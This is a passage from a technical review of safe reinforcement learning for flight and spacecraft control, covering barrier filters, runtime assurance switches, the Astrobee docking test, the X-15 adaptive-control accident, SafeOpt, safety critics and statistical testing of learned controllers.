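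With $\alpha=0.1$, the rule requires

$$-0.075-u\ge-0.1\times 0.5=-0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u\le-0.025.$$

The spacecraft must brake at 0.025 metres per second squared or more. If the policy outputs +0.05, the filter replaces it with the closest permitted command, −0.025. It leaves a command of −0.06 unchanged because that already obeys the rule.

Repeating the calculation at other speeds shows how the filter tightens:

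| Closing speed at 20 m (m/s) | $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Command sent when the policy requests +0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.125 | +0.05 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| 2.0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The filter starts braking gently at a speed where the switch still accepted requests to accelerate. At the speed limit, it requires exactly the thrusters' full braking power. In this example, a permitted command therefore exists everywhere in the safe set, as the guarantee requires.

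The filter also keeps any part of the command that does not affect the rule. If the policy outputs +0.05 towards the station and 0.03 sideways, the filter changes only the first number, whereas a switch that hands over to full braking would discard both.

Designers can write $h$ in different ways. The function $2ad-v^2$ from the previous section has the same boundary, but with the same $\alpha$ it would limit the acceleration to −0.042 instead of −0.025. Changing $\alpha$ has a larger effect. With $\alpha$ at 1 per second, the filter would allow any acceleration the thrusters can produce at a speed of 1.5 metres per second, and would step in later and more abruptly. Using the distance alone as $h$ would not work, because its rate of change is $-v$, which does not contain the command the filter needs to adjust.

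Like an implicit switch, an implicit filter simulates a backup controller, but it also calculates how a small change in the present command would alter the whole simulated path. Combining an explicit or implicit monitor with a switch or a filter gives four designs. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* defined one of each for a spacecraft docking in three dimensions, to test whether they were feasible and to compare their computing times. According to Hobbs and colleagues, explicit designs generally need less computing in flight than implicit ones, and switches less than filters.

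### Training with the check switched on

A runtime check can also protect a vehicle while its policy is still learning. Lu and colleagues describe a study by Dunlap and colleagues in which a check enforced a speed limit that changed during the approach while a policy learned to dock a satellite. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, then trained 880 policies to test how such checks affect learning. They compared policies trained with no check, with only a penalty for breaking the limit, and with each of the four designs.

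The docking tasks resemble benchmarks from a US Air Force research programme, described in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025). A 12-kilogram spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target. It succeeds if it comes within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and arriving faster counts as a crash. On the way, its speed must not exceed 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for every metre between it and the target.

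The table shows results for docking in two dimensions with an explicit switch. The learning algorithm was PPO, which learns only from the current policy's experience. Each row covers ten policies. After training, each policy was tested 100 times with the switch on and 100 times with it off. The last column is the average number of violations divided by the average length of a run.

| How the policy trained | Docked, switch on | Docked, switch off | Steps over a speed limit, switch off |
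|---|---|---|---|
| No switch, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 51% |
| Penalty for violations only | 67% | 68% | 0.2% |
| Switch only | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| Switch, with a penalty each time it intervened | 88% | 89% | 0.2% |
| Switch, learning from the corrected commands | 0% | 0% | almost 100% |

Policies trained with a switch but no penalty learned to fly too fast and rely on the switch to slow them down. With the switch off, they docked about as often but broke a speed limit on two-thirds of their steps, so their docking rate alone would not have revealed this reliance.

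A penalty for each intervention almost eliminated the violations but did not always stop policies from depending on the interventions. With an implicit switch in the same task, policies trained with the penalty docked in 73 per cent of tests with the switch on and 46 per cent with it off. For policies trained without the penalty, the rate fell from 92 to 34 per cent. In three dimensions, the penalised policies did equally well with the switch on or off. Hamilton and colleagues found that dependence varied with the random numbers used in training, so a team cannot tell in advance whether training will produce a dependent policy.

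A runtime guarantee can also be narrow. A policy could obey the switch's speed limit throughout the approach and still crash, because the limit at 20 metres is about 0.24 metres per second and a spacecraft that arrives at more than 0.2 metres per second has crashed.

#### Effects on learning speed

The ablation study gives mixed support to the claim, made by Hobbs and colleagues in their 2026 framework, that runtime checks speed up learning by keeping exploration within safe states. Policies trained with a penalty learned at about the same rate with or without the explicit switch. Across the four designs, policies trained with filters achieved their first successful dockings sooner, but those trained with switches needed less experience to reach high scores. In three dimensions, policies trained with an implicit filter did not improve at all.

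Hamilton and colleagues suggest that a switch intervenes only at the last moment, so the learner gathers more varied experience, while a filter keeps steering the learner away from the boundary. They recommend an explicit switch with a penalty for interventions if training has to be safe. When training does not have to be safe, as in a simulator, the penalty alone was the most reliable choice.

They also reran published studies of safe reinforcement learning from the original code and found that some comparisons had given the safe method easier starting positions or better-tuned settings. Almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for this, which is a reason to be wary of more favorable results.

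The learning algorithm also matters. A second algorithm, SAC, almost never learned to dock, with or without an explicit switch, perhaps because the reward had been designed for PPO. But SAC did better than PPO in *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026), where the policy chooses both a command and how long to hold it. SAC learned this task well under a runtime check, while PPO either issued commands as often as possible or kept triggering the check.

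#### Which command to learn from

When the check overrides a command, the learner can record either its own proposal or the command the vehicle carried out. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) argues for learning from the command carried out. If a car's policy steers towards an obstacle and the check replaces that command with one that steers around it, the next policy should build on the path around the obstacle. The paper's method does this by adding the corrections from earlier rounds to the new policy's output.

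In simulated tests of balancing a pendulum and following another car, the method avoided violations throughout training and learned faster than the same algorithms without a filter. Yet learning from corrected commands gave the worst results in the docking table. The methods differ in that Hamilton and colleagues only replaced the command in the training data and did not carry earlier corrections forward. Relabelling the data alone can evidently teach a policy very little, since PPO policies trained this way kept the pendulum upright for all 200 steps with the check on, but for only 65 on average with it off.

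#### Comparison with a cost budget

Haroon and colleagues also compared a runtime check with the Lagrangian method of keeping to a cost budget. Both used the same safety condition on three simulated systems: a pendulum, a pole on a cart, and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. The Lagrangian policies broke the condition up to 35 per cent of the time and needed more frequent commands. When the check was removed from training, the other policies also needed commands 1.27 to 1.84 times as often.

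Later studies have applied runtime checks to spacecraft that inspect other spacecraft. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) covers movement and rotation. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) uses quadrotors in a laboratory to imitate the spacecraft's motion.

### A failed docking on the space station

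On 27 May 2025, a backup controller had to take over from a learned policy that was flying NASA's Astrobee robot inside the International Space Station. Astrobee is cube-shaped, about 30 centimetres across, and moves using electric fans. The US Naval Research Laboratory ran the experiment, called APIARY. Chapin and colleagues believe it was the first time reinforcement learning had controlled a free-flying robot in space.

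The policy received the robot's position and orientation errors, along with its speeds of movement and rotation, and returned a force and a torque. It had learned in a simulator with varied targets and, in some experiments, varied masses. The team replaced only the part of Astrobee's software that normally calculates the force and torque. They kept the rest, including the standard controller, the software that estimates position from camera images, and a check on position error.

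The team had about seven minutes, and no astronaut assisted during the test. The robot attempted eight manoeuvres:

1. It undocked by moving half a metre away from its dock.
2. It turned 20 degrees one way.
3. It turned 20 degrees back.
4. It moved another half a metre.
5. It returned to a point in front of the dock.
6. It tried to dock and failed.
7. It returned to the point in front of the dock.
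8. It tried again and docked, while the ground had lost its signal.

During the first docking attempt, the robot's position error exceeded the team's threshold for the learned policy. The software automatically switched to the standard controller, which held the robot in place and prevented a possible collision. The system then waited, and a human operator started the second attempt.

Chapin and colleagues suspect that the position estimate was wrong, possibly because the station itself was moving. If so, the standard controller was relying on the same faulty estimate when it took over. It could still keep the robot stationary, but a backup that shares a sensor with the policy might fail with a larger error or a faster vehicle.

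The check was also simpler than the monitors described above because it reacted to an error that had already occurred and did not predict whether the robot could still recover. This was enough for a slow, light robot with a competent backup controller. In the earlier docking example, a collision could already be unavoidable by the time an error was visible.

The policy failed one of its two dockings, and the safe outcome also depended on the error check, the standard controller and the operator. The flight is evidence that a learned policy can fly with protection, but it gives no reason to prefer the policy for these manoeuvres, because the standard controller was more accurate in the team's tests. InnoCube's policy, by contrast, completed its manoeuvres without help from the Safety Cage.

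Lu and colleagues likewise point out that when a learned policy on a spacecraft works alongside conventional controllers and safety checks, the reported performance is that of the whole system. Researchers can separate the contributions by reporting how often the check intervened and, in simulation, how the system performs without it. Papers sometimes omit this information. For example, Hobbs and colleagues report in their 2026 framework that a learned policy on a small satellite kept a sensor pointed at least 45 degrees from the Sun in orbit, but they leave the performance of its runtime checks to a later paper.

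### When the guarantee fails

#### The model is wrong

A filter's proof applies only to the equations in its model. If one of the docking spacecraft's thrusters fails, the filter may command braking of 0.1 while the remaining thrusters deliver only 0.08. Every command still satisfies the inequality in the model, but the spacecraft drifts across the boundary and eventually hits the station.

Engineers can allow for bounded errors by requiring the rule to hold under the worst disturbance they expect. If a disturbance could accelerate the spacecraft towards the station at up to 0.01 metres per second squared, the filter would have to command braking of 0.11 metres per second squared at the old speed limit. The thrusters cannot brake that hard, so the designers must first lower the speed limit.

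Cheng and colleagues' filter estimates the size of the model's error from data. It starts out restrictive and becomes less so as the estimate improves. The guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, and only if the statistical assumptions behind the estimate are right. A 5 per cent chance of failure would be far too high for a vehicle with no replacement.

Some guarantees do not apply to the vehicle being flown. Haroon and colleagues' proof for their backup controller assumes simplified, linear equations near a steady state, a command within the motors' limits, and a numerical condition on how long the vehicle holds each command. Their simulated three-dimensional quadrotor did not meet the numerical condition. The trained policy flew it without ever triggering the backup, which is encouraging, but the test therefore did not show whether the backup would have worked.

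#### The state estimate is wrong

Even a perfect filter can fail to protect a vehicle if its position estimate is wrong, because it checks commands against the wrong position. This is why the filtered quadrotor in Paudel and Borquez's simulations usually hit its obstacle. The same bad reading may also cause errors in the policy, the monitor and the backup controller at once, as may have happened on the space station.

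A common argument for adding a monitor depends on the policy and the monitor failing independently. If they do, and the policy issues a fatal command on 1 flight in 100 while the monitor misses 1 such command in 1,000, the vehicle should be lost on only 1 flight in 100,000. But if a faulty sensor causes both failures, the monitor may miss the fatal command nearly every time.

#### No permitted command exists

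Sometimes no available command satisfies the filter's rule, for instance because a gust has pushed the vehicle out of the safe set or because two rules conflict. Cheng and colleagues allow a violation in such cases but give it a very large penalty, so that the filter chooses the command with the smallest violation. This is reasonable for a rule with some margin, such as the distance between two cars. It does not help the docking spacecraft, because a small excess of speed grows into a large one. A spacecraft that is 0.1 metres per second over the limit at 20 metres will hit the station at 0.64 metres per second, even with full braking.

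Safety rules for aircraft can also conflict. For example, an aircraft might dive to avoid another aircraft and hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe two solutions. The first system picks a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it is expensive to develop. The second has a separate monitor for each danger and responds to the most urgent one first. Its parts are easier to verify, but the aircraft may, for example, enter forbidden airspace while avoiding the ground.

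#### The command arrives late

The barrier rule assumes continuous control, but a computer updates its commands at intervals. The docking filter's command of −0.025 metres per second squared was right at 20 metres and 1.5 metres per second. If the spacecraft held that command for 10 seconds, it would be 6.25 metres away and moving at 1.25 metres per second. That is above the limit of 1.12 at that distance, so it could no longer stop in time. Updating the command every second avoids this.

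Delays are more dangerous near the boundary of the safe set. A spacecraft approaching the station at 2 metres per second from 20 metres away has to brake at once. If a slow computer or valve delays braking by one second, the spacecraft hits the station at 0.63 metres per second, about six times the fastest contact that the docking standard allows. Designers therefore have to account for the longest possible delay when they calculate the safe set.

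#### The monitor or the backup is faulty

If the monitor fails, it can miss a danger or cause one. A faulty navigation unit could make the F-16's system roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks the equipment it depends on and stays inactive if any of it has failed. This avoids a fatal manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection.

Monitoring the learned policy as well can give earlier warning of trouble. For the small satellite that had to avoid the Sun, Hobbs and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict from the network's internal signals whether it would keep meeting its requirements. On the flight data, the prediction began to fall about 350 seconds before the satellite, turning away to avoid the Sun as intended, stopped pointing closely enough at its target. One success cannot show how often such a model would miss a real problem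 or raise a false alarm.

A change in the situation can make a backup controller unsafe. With an implicit monitor, the controller does not have to find a new safe path every time. When it fails to find one, the vehicle can follow the last path the monitor approved, provided that path ends somewhere safe and nothing has moved into the way.

Regulators and manufacturers are starting to agree on how to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup controller. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, discuss the second revision of an industry standard for runtime assurance on uncrewed aircraft. The first version followed the Simplex design, in which the proof of safety depends mainly on these three parts. The standard lets developers use a network they cannot fully verify on an aircraft, as long as they can verify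 everything between it and the controls.

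## Learning on the real vehicle in small steps

A runtime check can keep a learned policy inside the safe set, but it cannot improve the policy when the vehicle changes. Parts wear out, fuel burns off, a new payload shifts the balance, and damage can alter an aircraft in ways that no simulator covered. A controller that keeps learning in flight could adjust to these changes, but it could also adjust in the wrong direction. A self-adjusting controller contributed to a fatal accident decades before reinforcement learning was used on aircraft.

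### The X-15 accident of 1967

The X-15 was a US rocket plane that flew from dense air to the edge of space. Its tail surfaces were very effective in dense air but had almost no effect near the top of a flight, so no single control setting worked throughout. On one of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, the MH-96 system chose the settings automatically.

The main setting was the gain, which is how far a control surface moves to oppose each degree per second of unwanted rotation. With a gain of 0.5, a rotation of 4 degrees per second moves the surface 2 degrees. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 raised the gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then adjusted it to keep the oscillation small. When the aircraft descended into thicker air, the surfaces became more effective, the oscillation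 grew, and the MH-96 lowered the gain.

The MH-96 used adaptive control, not reinforcement learning. It followed a fixed rule, received no reward and did not try out actions to compare their results. But both methods adjust a controller during flight based on what happens, and misleading signals can cause either to adjust it badly.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams piloted the X-15-3's 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the accident in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Managers had not required environmental tests of such equipment. Warning lights came on, and the nose drifted slowly to the right. The aircraft then went out of control at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5 (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014, *The X-15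 3-65 Accident*).

The aircraft spun three times and came out in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 started to oscillate violently, driving the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault set off the accident and that the oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They think ground controllers could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it at the first clear signs of trouble. They also think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation by switching off the MH-96 when he took manual control. Engineers already knew that the system tended to oscillate when its gain was near maximum.

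The X-15-3 had briefly lost roll control on two earlier flights. NASA found that both times, large commands had masked the small oscillation that the MH-96 used to set its gain, so it raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The tail surfaces, which controlled both pitch and roll, then moved as fast as they could to control pitch and could not also control roll.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the crash the only flight accident to have killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in a detailed simulation and used the lessons to design an adaptive controller with a mathematical proof of correctness.

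### Expanding a safe region

People usually learn dangerous skills in small steps. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice with a radio-controlled helicopter who barely lifts it off the ground, puts it down, and repeats this a few times. Until the novice has more skill, he or she keeps the helicopter low enough to land safely if it is shut down.

Cautious exploration turns this habit into a procedure:

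1. Start with a policy or setting that is already known to be safe.
2. Fit a model to the results so far. The model must predict what an untried setting would do and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Work out the worst plausible result for each untried setting, and allow only those whose worst result is still acceptable.
4. Try one of the allowed settings, usually one whose result is very uncertain.
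5. Update the model with the result, enlarge the safe region if the evidence permits, and return to step 3.

The usual model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. Under this model, nearby settings are likely to give similar results, so a measurement reduces the uncertainty a lot for settings close to the one tested and hardly at all for distant ones.

Suppose a quadrotor flies the same manoeuvre beside a wall with different gains, and engineers measure its smallest clearance from the wall each time. Before any flights, their predictions have a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and random effects such as draughts add 5 centimetres to each measurement. For a common choice of smoothness, the variance of the prediction at gain $x$ after one flight at gain $x_1$ is

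$$\sigma^2(x)=20^2-\frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{20^2+5^2},\qquad k(x,x_1)=20^2\,e^{-(x-x_1)^2/8}.$$

The standard deviation falls from 20 to about 5 centimetres at the tested gain. It is 16 centimetres two units away and almost 20 six units away.

### SafeOpt and a worked example

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, built an algorithm called SafeOpt on this idea. It looks for the setting with the highest score and tries never to test one whose score is below a threshold $h$. Besides the Gaussian process, it uses a limit $L$ on how fast the score can change. It declares an untried setting $x'$ safe if, for some setting $x$ already in the safe set,

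$$\ell(x)-L\,|x-x'|\ge h$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the pessimistic estimate of the score at $x$.

For the quadrotor, let the score be the clearance in centimetres and the threshold be 20. Assume that the clearance changes by at most 20 centimetres per unit of gain, and take the pessimistic estimate to be 10 centimetres (about two standard deviations) below the measurement. A gain of 2 is known to be safe, and the first flight there leaves 60 centimetres. The pessimistic estimate is 50, which is 30 above the threshold, so the engineers can move 30/20 = 1.5 units away and allow gains up to 3.5. If they test the highest permitted gain each time, the safe region grows as follows:

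| Flight | Gain | Measured clearance (cm) | Pessimistic estimate (cm) | Highest gain now allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 60 | 50 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 85 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 70 | 60 | 8.25 |
| 4 | 8.25 | 34 | 24 | 8.45 |

The steps are large when there is plenty of clearance and get smaller near the limit. Flying four times at a gain of 8.25, instead of once, would halve the uncertainty. If the average were still 34, the highest permitted gain would then rise to 8.7.

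SafeOpt also has to find the best gain, which is rarely the highest safe one. With this limit on the slope, a gain of 4.5 could still leave as much as 115 centimetres, so the algorithm would go back and test gains between 3.5 and 6.25.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designers choose, every test SafeOpt runs is safe and the algorithm eventually comes close to the best setting it can safely reach. A better setting may exist on the far side of an unsafe region, but SafeOpt won't cross that region to find it. The proof assumes at least one safe starting point, bounded noise and a correct limit on how sharply the score can change.

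That last assumption is the dangerous one for aircraft. If the quadrotor began to oscillate at gains above 6.25 and its clearance then fell by 40 centimetres per unit of gain, it would need 10 centimetres more room than it had on the fourth flight and would hit the wall. The first three flights would have shown no sign of the problem. The MH-96 went from helpful to destructive in a similar way, because a small increase in gain can make a stable aircraft unstable.

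Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation for people with spinal injuries. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used SafeOpt to tune a quadrotor's controller, starting from settings that worked poorly. They report that it improved the controller quickly and safely without human intervention. Berkenkamp (2016) extended the theory to several simultaneous safety constraints, so that a team can limit, for example, both speed and tracking error.

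These tests adjusted a few settings of a conventional control law, and each setting needed a new trial from the same starting point. That is easy to arrange for a quadrotor in a laboratory but impossible for a lander during its descent.

### Learning the dynamics without leaving the safe set

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, removed the need for resets by applying the same caution to states. Their method begins with an approximate model of the vehicle and uses a Gaussian process to learn the model's errors. It also uses a Lyapunov function $v$, which works like an energy that must fall as the vehicle returns to its target. The method trusts a policy $\pi$ within a region only if, at every grid point $x$ there,

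$$u(x,\pi(x))<v(x)-L_{\Delta v}\,\tau$$

where $u$ is the pessimistic prediction of the energy after the next step. The last term allows for states between the grid points. It grows with the grid spacing $\tau$ and with $L_{\Delta v}$, which limits how sharply the change in energy can vary from one state to the next.

Among the actions that should keep the vehicle inside this region, the learner then picks the one with the most uncertain outcome, tries it, and updates the model. Better predictions let it certify a larger region and improve the policy. If it reaches the edge of the region, it stops exploring and uses the current certified policy to move back from the edge.

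The guarantee requires smooth dynamics without random disturbances, a model with correct error bounds, a suitable Lyapunov function and an initial policy that is safe in some small region. The exploration part of the proof also assumes that the learner can measure the full state.

The only test was balancing a simulated pendulum upright with a weak motor. The initial model underestimated the pendulum's mass and left out friction. After 50 measurements, the safe region had grown and the control had improved greatly, and the pendulum never fell.

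To learn faster, the team replaced the error bounds from the proof with narrower ones of two standard deviations. These hold with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states together, so the theorem's full guarantee did not apply to the experiment. The pendulum has only two state variables, and Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that checking a grid becomes impractical as the number of variables grows.

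### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as being able to return home. An exploration policy has safety level $\delta$ if, whenever someone recalls the vehicle, a return policy gets it home with probability at least $\delta$. For a helicopter, "home" can mean a safe landing.

The definition requires one return policy that works across the plausible maps, rather than a different one for each. Suppose either the northern or the southern route leads a rover home, but it is uncertain which. A way home certainly exists, but a rover that picks a route at random has only a 50 per cent chance of taking it.

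Deciding whether any policy meets this condition is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel instead use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Every policy that meets the stricter condition is safe, but some safe policies do not meet it.

They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars, based on real terrain data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave. A rover using an ordinary exploration method soon got stuck in one. At a safety level of 0.98, the cautious rover learned 2.4 times as much about the terrain as the ordinary one, and at 0.70 it learned 11 times as much.

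Caution improved exploration here because a stuck rover cannot explore any further. But a safety level of 0.70 still allows up to a 30 per cent chance of never getting home, and a level of 1.0 was impossible on this terrain. The method also depends on prior beliefs about the map. When the team enforced the 0.98 level on the average of the possible maps, ignoring the uncertainty, the rover did as badly as with no safety condition.

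To begin safely, methods from 2025 and 2026 still need a known limit on the model's error, a cautious starting policy like the one Wendl and colleagues use, or at least one reset.

### Safety critics

A safety critic is a neural network that estimates the chance that an action will lead to failure, so that the learner can reject risky actions. It needs no model of the vehicle. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train one from a single signal that is 1 when a catastrophic failure occurs and 0 otherwise.

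A critic trained on few examples could easily rate an unfamiliar action as safe. To prevent this, the team reverses the sign of the extra term in conservative Q-learning, so that the term raises the estimated chance of failure for actions that the policy favours but the data rarely contain.

During training, the policy proposes an action and the critic estimates its risk. If the risk is above a threshold $\epsilon$, the policy proposes another, up to 100 times. The threshold depends on the recent record:

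$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\left(\chi-\hat{V}_C\right)$$

where $\chi$ is the permitted chance of failure per run, $\hat{V}_C$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, a limit of 3 per cent and a recent failure rate of 1 per cent, the critic rejects any action with an estimated risk above 0.0002. If the recent rate exceeds the limit, the threshold becomes negative and normally no action can pass.

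If no proposed action passes, the vehicle still has to do something, so the method picks the one with the lowest estimated risk. This makes its veto weaker than that of a runtime check with a proven backup controller.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method in simulation on tasks including driving around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm and walking on four legs. The method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods for safe exploration, usually without hurting performance. The walking robot began with a policy that could already stand.

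Failures still occurred when the team set the permitted chance of failure to zero. "Quite a few" happened early in training, when the critic's estimates were still poor, and the average failure rate took about 500 runs to settle below the specified limits. According to the paper, a learner that has only a failure signal must fail a few times.

The reason is the same as in the example of the two worlds that look identical until the learner acts. Before the first failure, every recorded example is labeled 0, so the data gives no way to tell a fatal action from a harmless one. A critic that overestimates risk will rate every unfamiliar action as dangerous, but it must eventually allow some of them or the learner will never improve.

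The paper also proves that, if designers tighten the limit on a suitable schedule, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the amount of experience, so four times as much experience at most doubles the bound on failures. This is a good result for a robot that can get up after a fall, but it is less useful for a single spacecraft, which could be lost in its first failure.

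A team can train the critic on failures from a simulator or old records before using it on a real vehicle. This is probably the only sensible way to use a critic in flight, but the critic will recognise only the kinds of failure it was trained on.

### Flight controllers that learn as they fly

Most work on in-flight learning for full-size aircraft aims to cope with faults. NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center tested adaptive control, which the MH-96 also used, on a full-scale F-18. Pavlock, Larson and Less explain that the purpose was to improve safety after structural damage or the failure of a control surface.

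Researchers at Delft University of Technology have combined reinforcement learning with a simple model that the aircraft keeps updating in flight. Over a fraction of a second, even a complicated aircraft responds almost linearly, so the change in its state depends on the previous change and the change in command:

$$\Delta x_{t+1}\approx F\,\Delta x_t+G\,\Delta u_t.$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ is the command, and $F$ and $G$ are numbers that the controller estimates from the latest measurements. Suppose one extra degree of elevator normally changes the pitch rate by 0.5 degrees per second in one step, and damage to the tail cuts this to 0.3. The estimate of $G$ soon falls to 0.3, and the controller will learn to move the elevator about 1.7 times as far to get the same response, even if nobody predicted that kind of damage or included it in a simulator.

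The Delft group developed these controllers mainly on a simulated Cessna Citation, a small business jet, and in 2024 reported flight tests on the real aircraft. The group tested its separate safety algorithm, SHERPA, in simulation. SHERPA predicts whether the system can return to safety after an exploratory action. Testing online learning in flight on a healthy aircraft is a real advance, but it does not show that the aircraft could learn to fly safely after serious damage.

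Learning from small changes is also less reliable in calm flight. If the pilot moves the elevator by only 0.1 degrees, the pitch rate changes by 0.05 degrees per second, which may be no larger than the noise in the gyroscope. The estimate of $G$ can then drift, and the error shows up only when the controller next has to act. The MH-96 had a related problem. NASA found that its gain could creep too high while the aircraft was hardly moving, and that a sudden movement then caused brief shaking. Moving the controls slightly on purpose would give the estimator better data, but this is also a form of exploration.

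### When the vehicle changes during learning

Cautious exploration assumes that the vehicle does not change during learning. SafeOpt, for example, never removes a setting from its safe set, because its theory assumes that old measurements remain as valid as new ones.

Suppose the quadrotor beside the wall damages a rotor after its fourth flight and loses 30 centimetres of clearance at every gain. At a gain of 8.25 it now clears the wall by only 4 centimetres, but the algorithm still classifies that gain as safe. The engineers would have to discard the old results and return to the original gain of 2, where the clearance is now 30 centimetres. After one new flight, the pessimistic estimate at that gain would be exactly 20 centimetres, the minimum allowed, so they could not yet try any other gain.

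A learner can give less weight to old data, which helps it notice changes sooner but leaves it more uncertain the rest of the time. It then shrinks its safe region whenever it has not tested the edge recently. This may be acceptable for slow changes such as wear. A sudden fault is harder to handle, because the vehicle may already be outside its new safe region when the first unusual measurement arrives.

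Runtime checks such as barrier filters have the same problem, because the damage that motivates learning also makes their model of the vehicle wrong. The learner and the runtime checks would have to adapt at the same time.

### Adapting or freezing

The X-15's record gives evidence both for and against adaptive control. In simulator tests, NASA changed the aircraft's aerodynamics so much that nobody could fly it without assistance, and the MH-96 adaptive controller still gave it acceptable handling. The real aircraft's handling did not change when it flew with a half-inch coating of experimental material on one tail surface. The MH-96 was also clearly better than fixed settings during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest.

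In most other phases of flight, however, pilots rated the X-15s with fixed settings similarly. A fixed controller that tolerates a wide range of conditions can provide much of the benefit of an adaptive one. InnoCube's frozen policy likewise used feedback to correct errors that had not occurred in training when the satellite's wheels stopped responding.

Adaptation can also make problems harder for the people supervising the controller to notice. The MH-96 compensated so well that pilots generally did not notice when its electronic components failed, and it removed some of the familiar cues that their airspeed was changing. If a controller masks a fault until it can no longer compensate, a safety pilot is unlikely to take over in time.

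Learning in small steps can also take too long. Adams had 17 seconds between the start of the oscillation and the break-up. SafeOpt needs a complete trial for each new setting, and even the simulated pendulum needed 50 measurements. Such methods suit slow changes, but an aircraft with sudden damage needs a controller that can already handle the fault or adjust within seconds.

Whether in-flight adaptation is worth its risk depends mostly on how it affects healthy vehicles, because they make nearly all flights. Suppose serious damage occurs on 1 flight in 100,000, and adaptation cuts the chance of a crash after such damage from 90 to 30 per cent. It then prevents 0.6 crashes per 100,000 flights. If it also causes one crash per 100,000 flights on undamaged aircraft, it increases the total number of crashes.

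Designers can improve this balance by switching adaptation on only after a fault, if they can detect faults reliably. They can also limit how far the controller may change and keep the original policy ready to take over. The quadrotor controller, for example, returns to its pre-flight policy near its safety limits. When the change is slow and the vehicle can wait, learning on the ground from flight data is safer still. InnoCube's team retrained its network this way between manoeuvres and could test the new version before uploading it to the satellite.

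Freezing the policy during flight is the better default for a vehicle with no replacement. It also simplifies certification, since engineers can test the same software that will fly. The case for adapting in flight is strongest when the frozen controller is about to lose the vehicle, because even a risky adjustment may then be an improvement.

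## Testing a learned controller before it is trusted

A few dozen flights can show that a frozen policy usually works, but no test programme is long enough to show directly that it almost never fails. Engineers therefore also search for failures, prove what they can mathematically, and introduce real components in stages.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller fails at random, $\lambda$ times per flight hour on average. Its chance of getting through $T$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$. After a perfect test, engineers can rule out any failure rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

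$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}.$$

After 300 hours without a failure, engineers can use the statistical rule of three to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the controller fails less than once per 100 hours. The rule also works for more than about 30 flights or manoeuvres. For fewer, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$ after $n$ successes in a row. Such short records are weak evidence of safety. The InnoCube satellite's seven successful manoeuvres, for example, are consistent with a failure rate as high as 35 per cent.

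To show that a controller fails less than once in a billion flight hours, a team needs three billion hours of flight without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take 342 years. A single failure in that time, even by chance, would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) puts the requirement for autonomous controllers even higher, at possibly hundreds of billions of hours.

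A simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time on 1,000 computers could cover three billion hours in about four months. But the measured failure rate would be that of the simulated aircraft, and nobody could show that the real one fails as rarely. The rule of three also assumes that the test conditions match those in service, so a million hours in calm air would be little evidence of safety in storms.

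### Where one in a billion comes from

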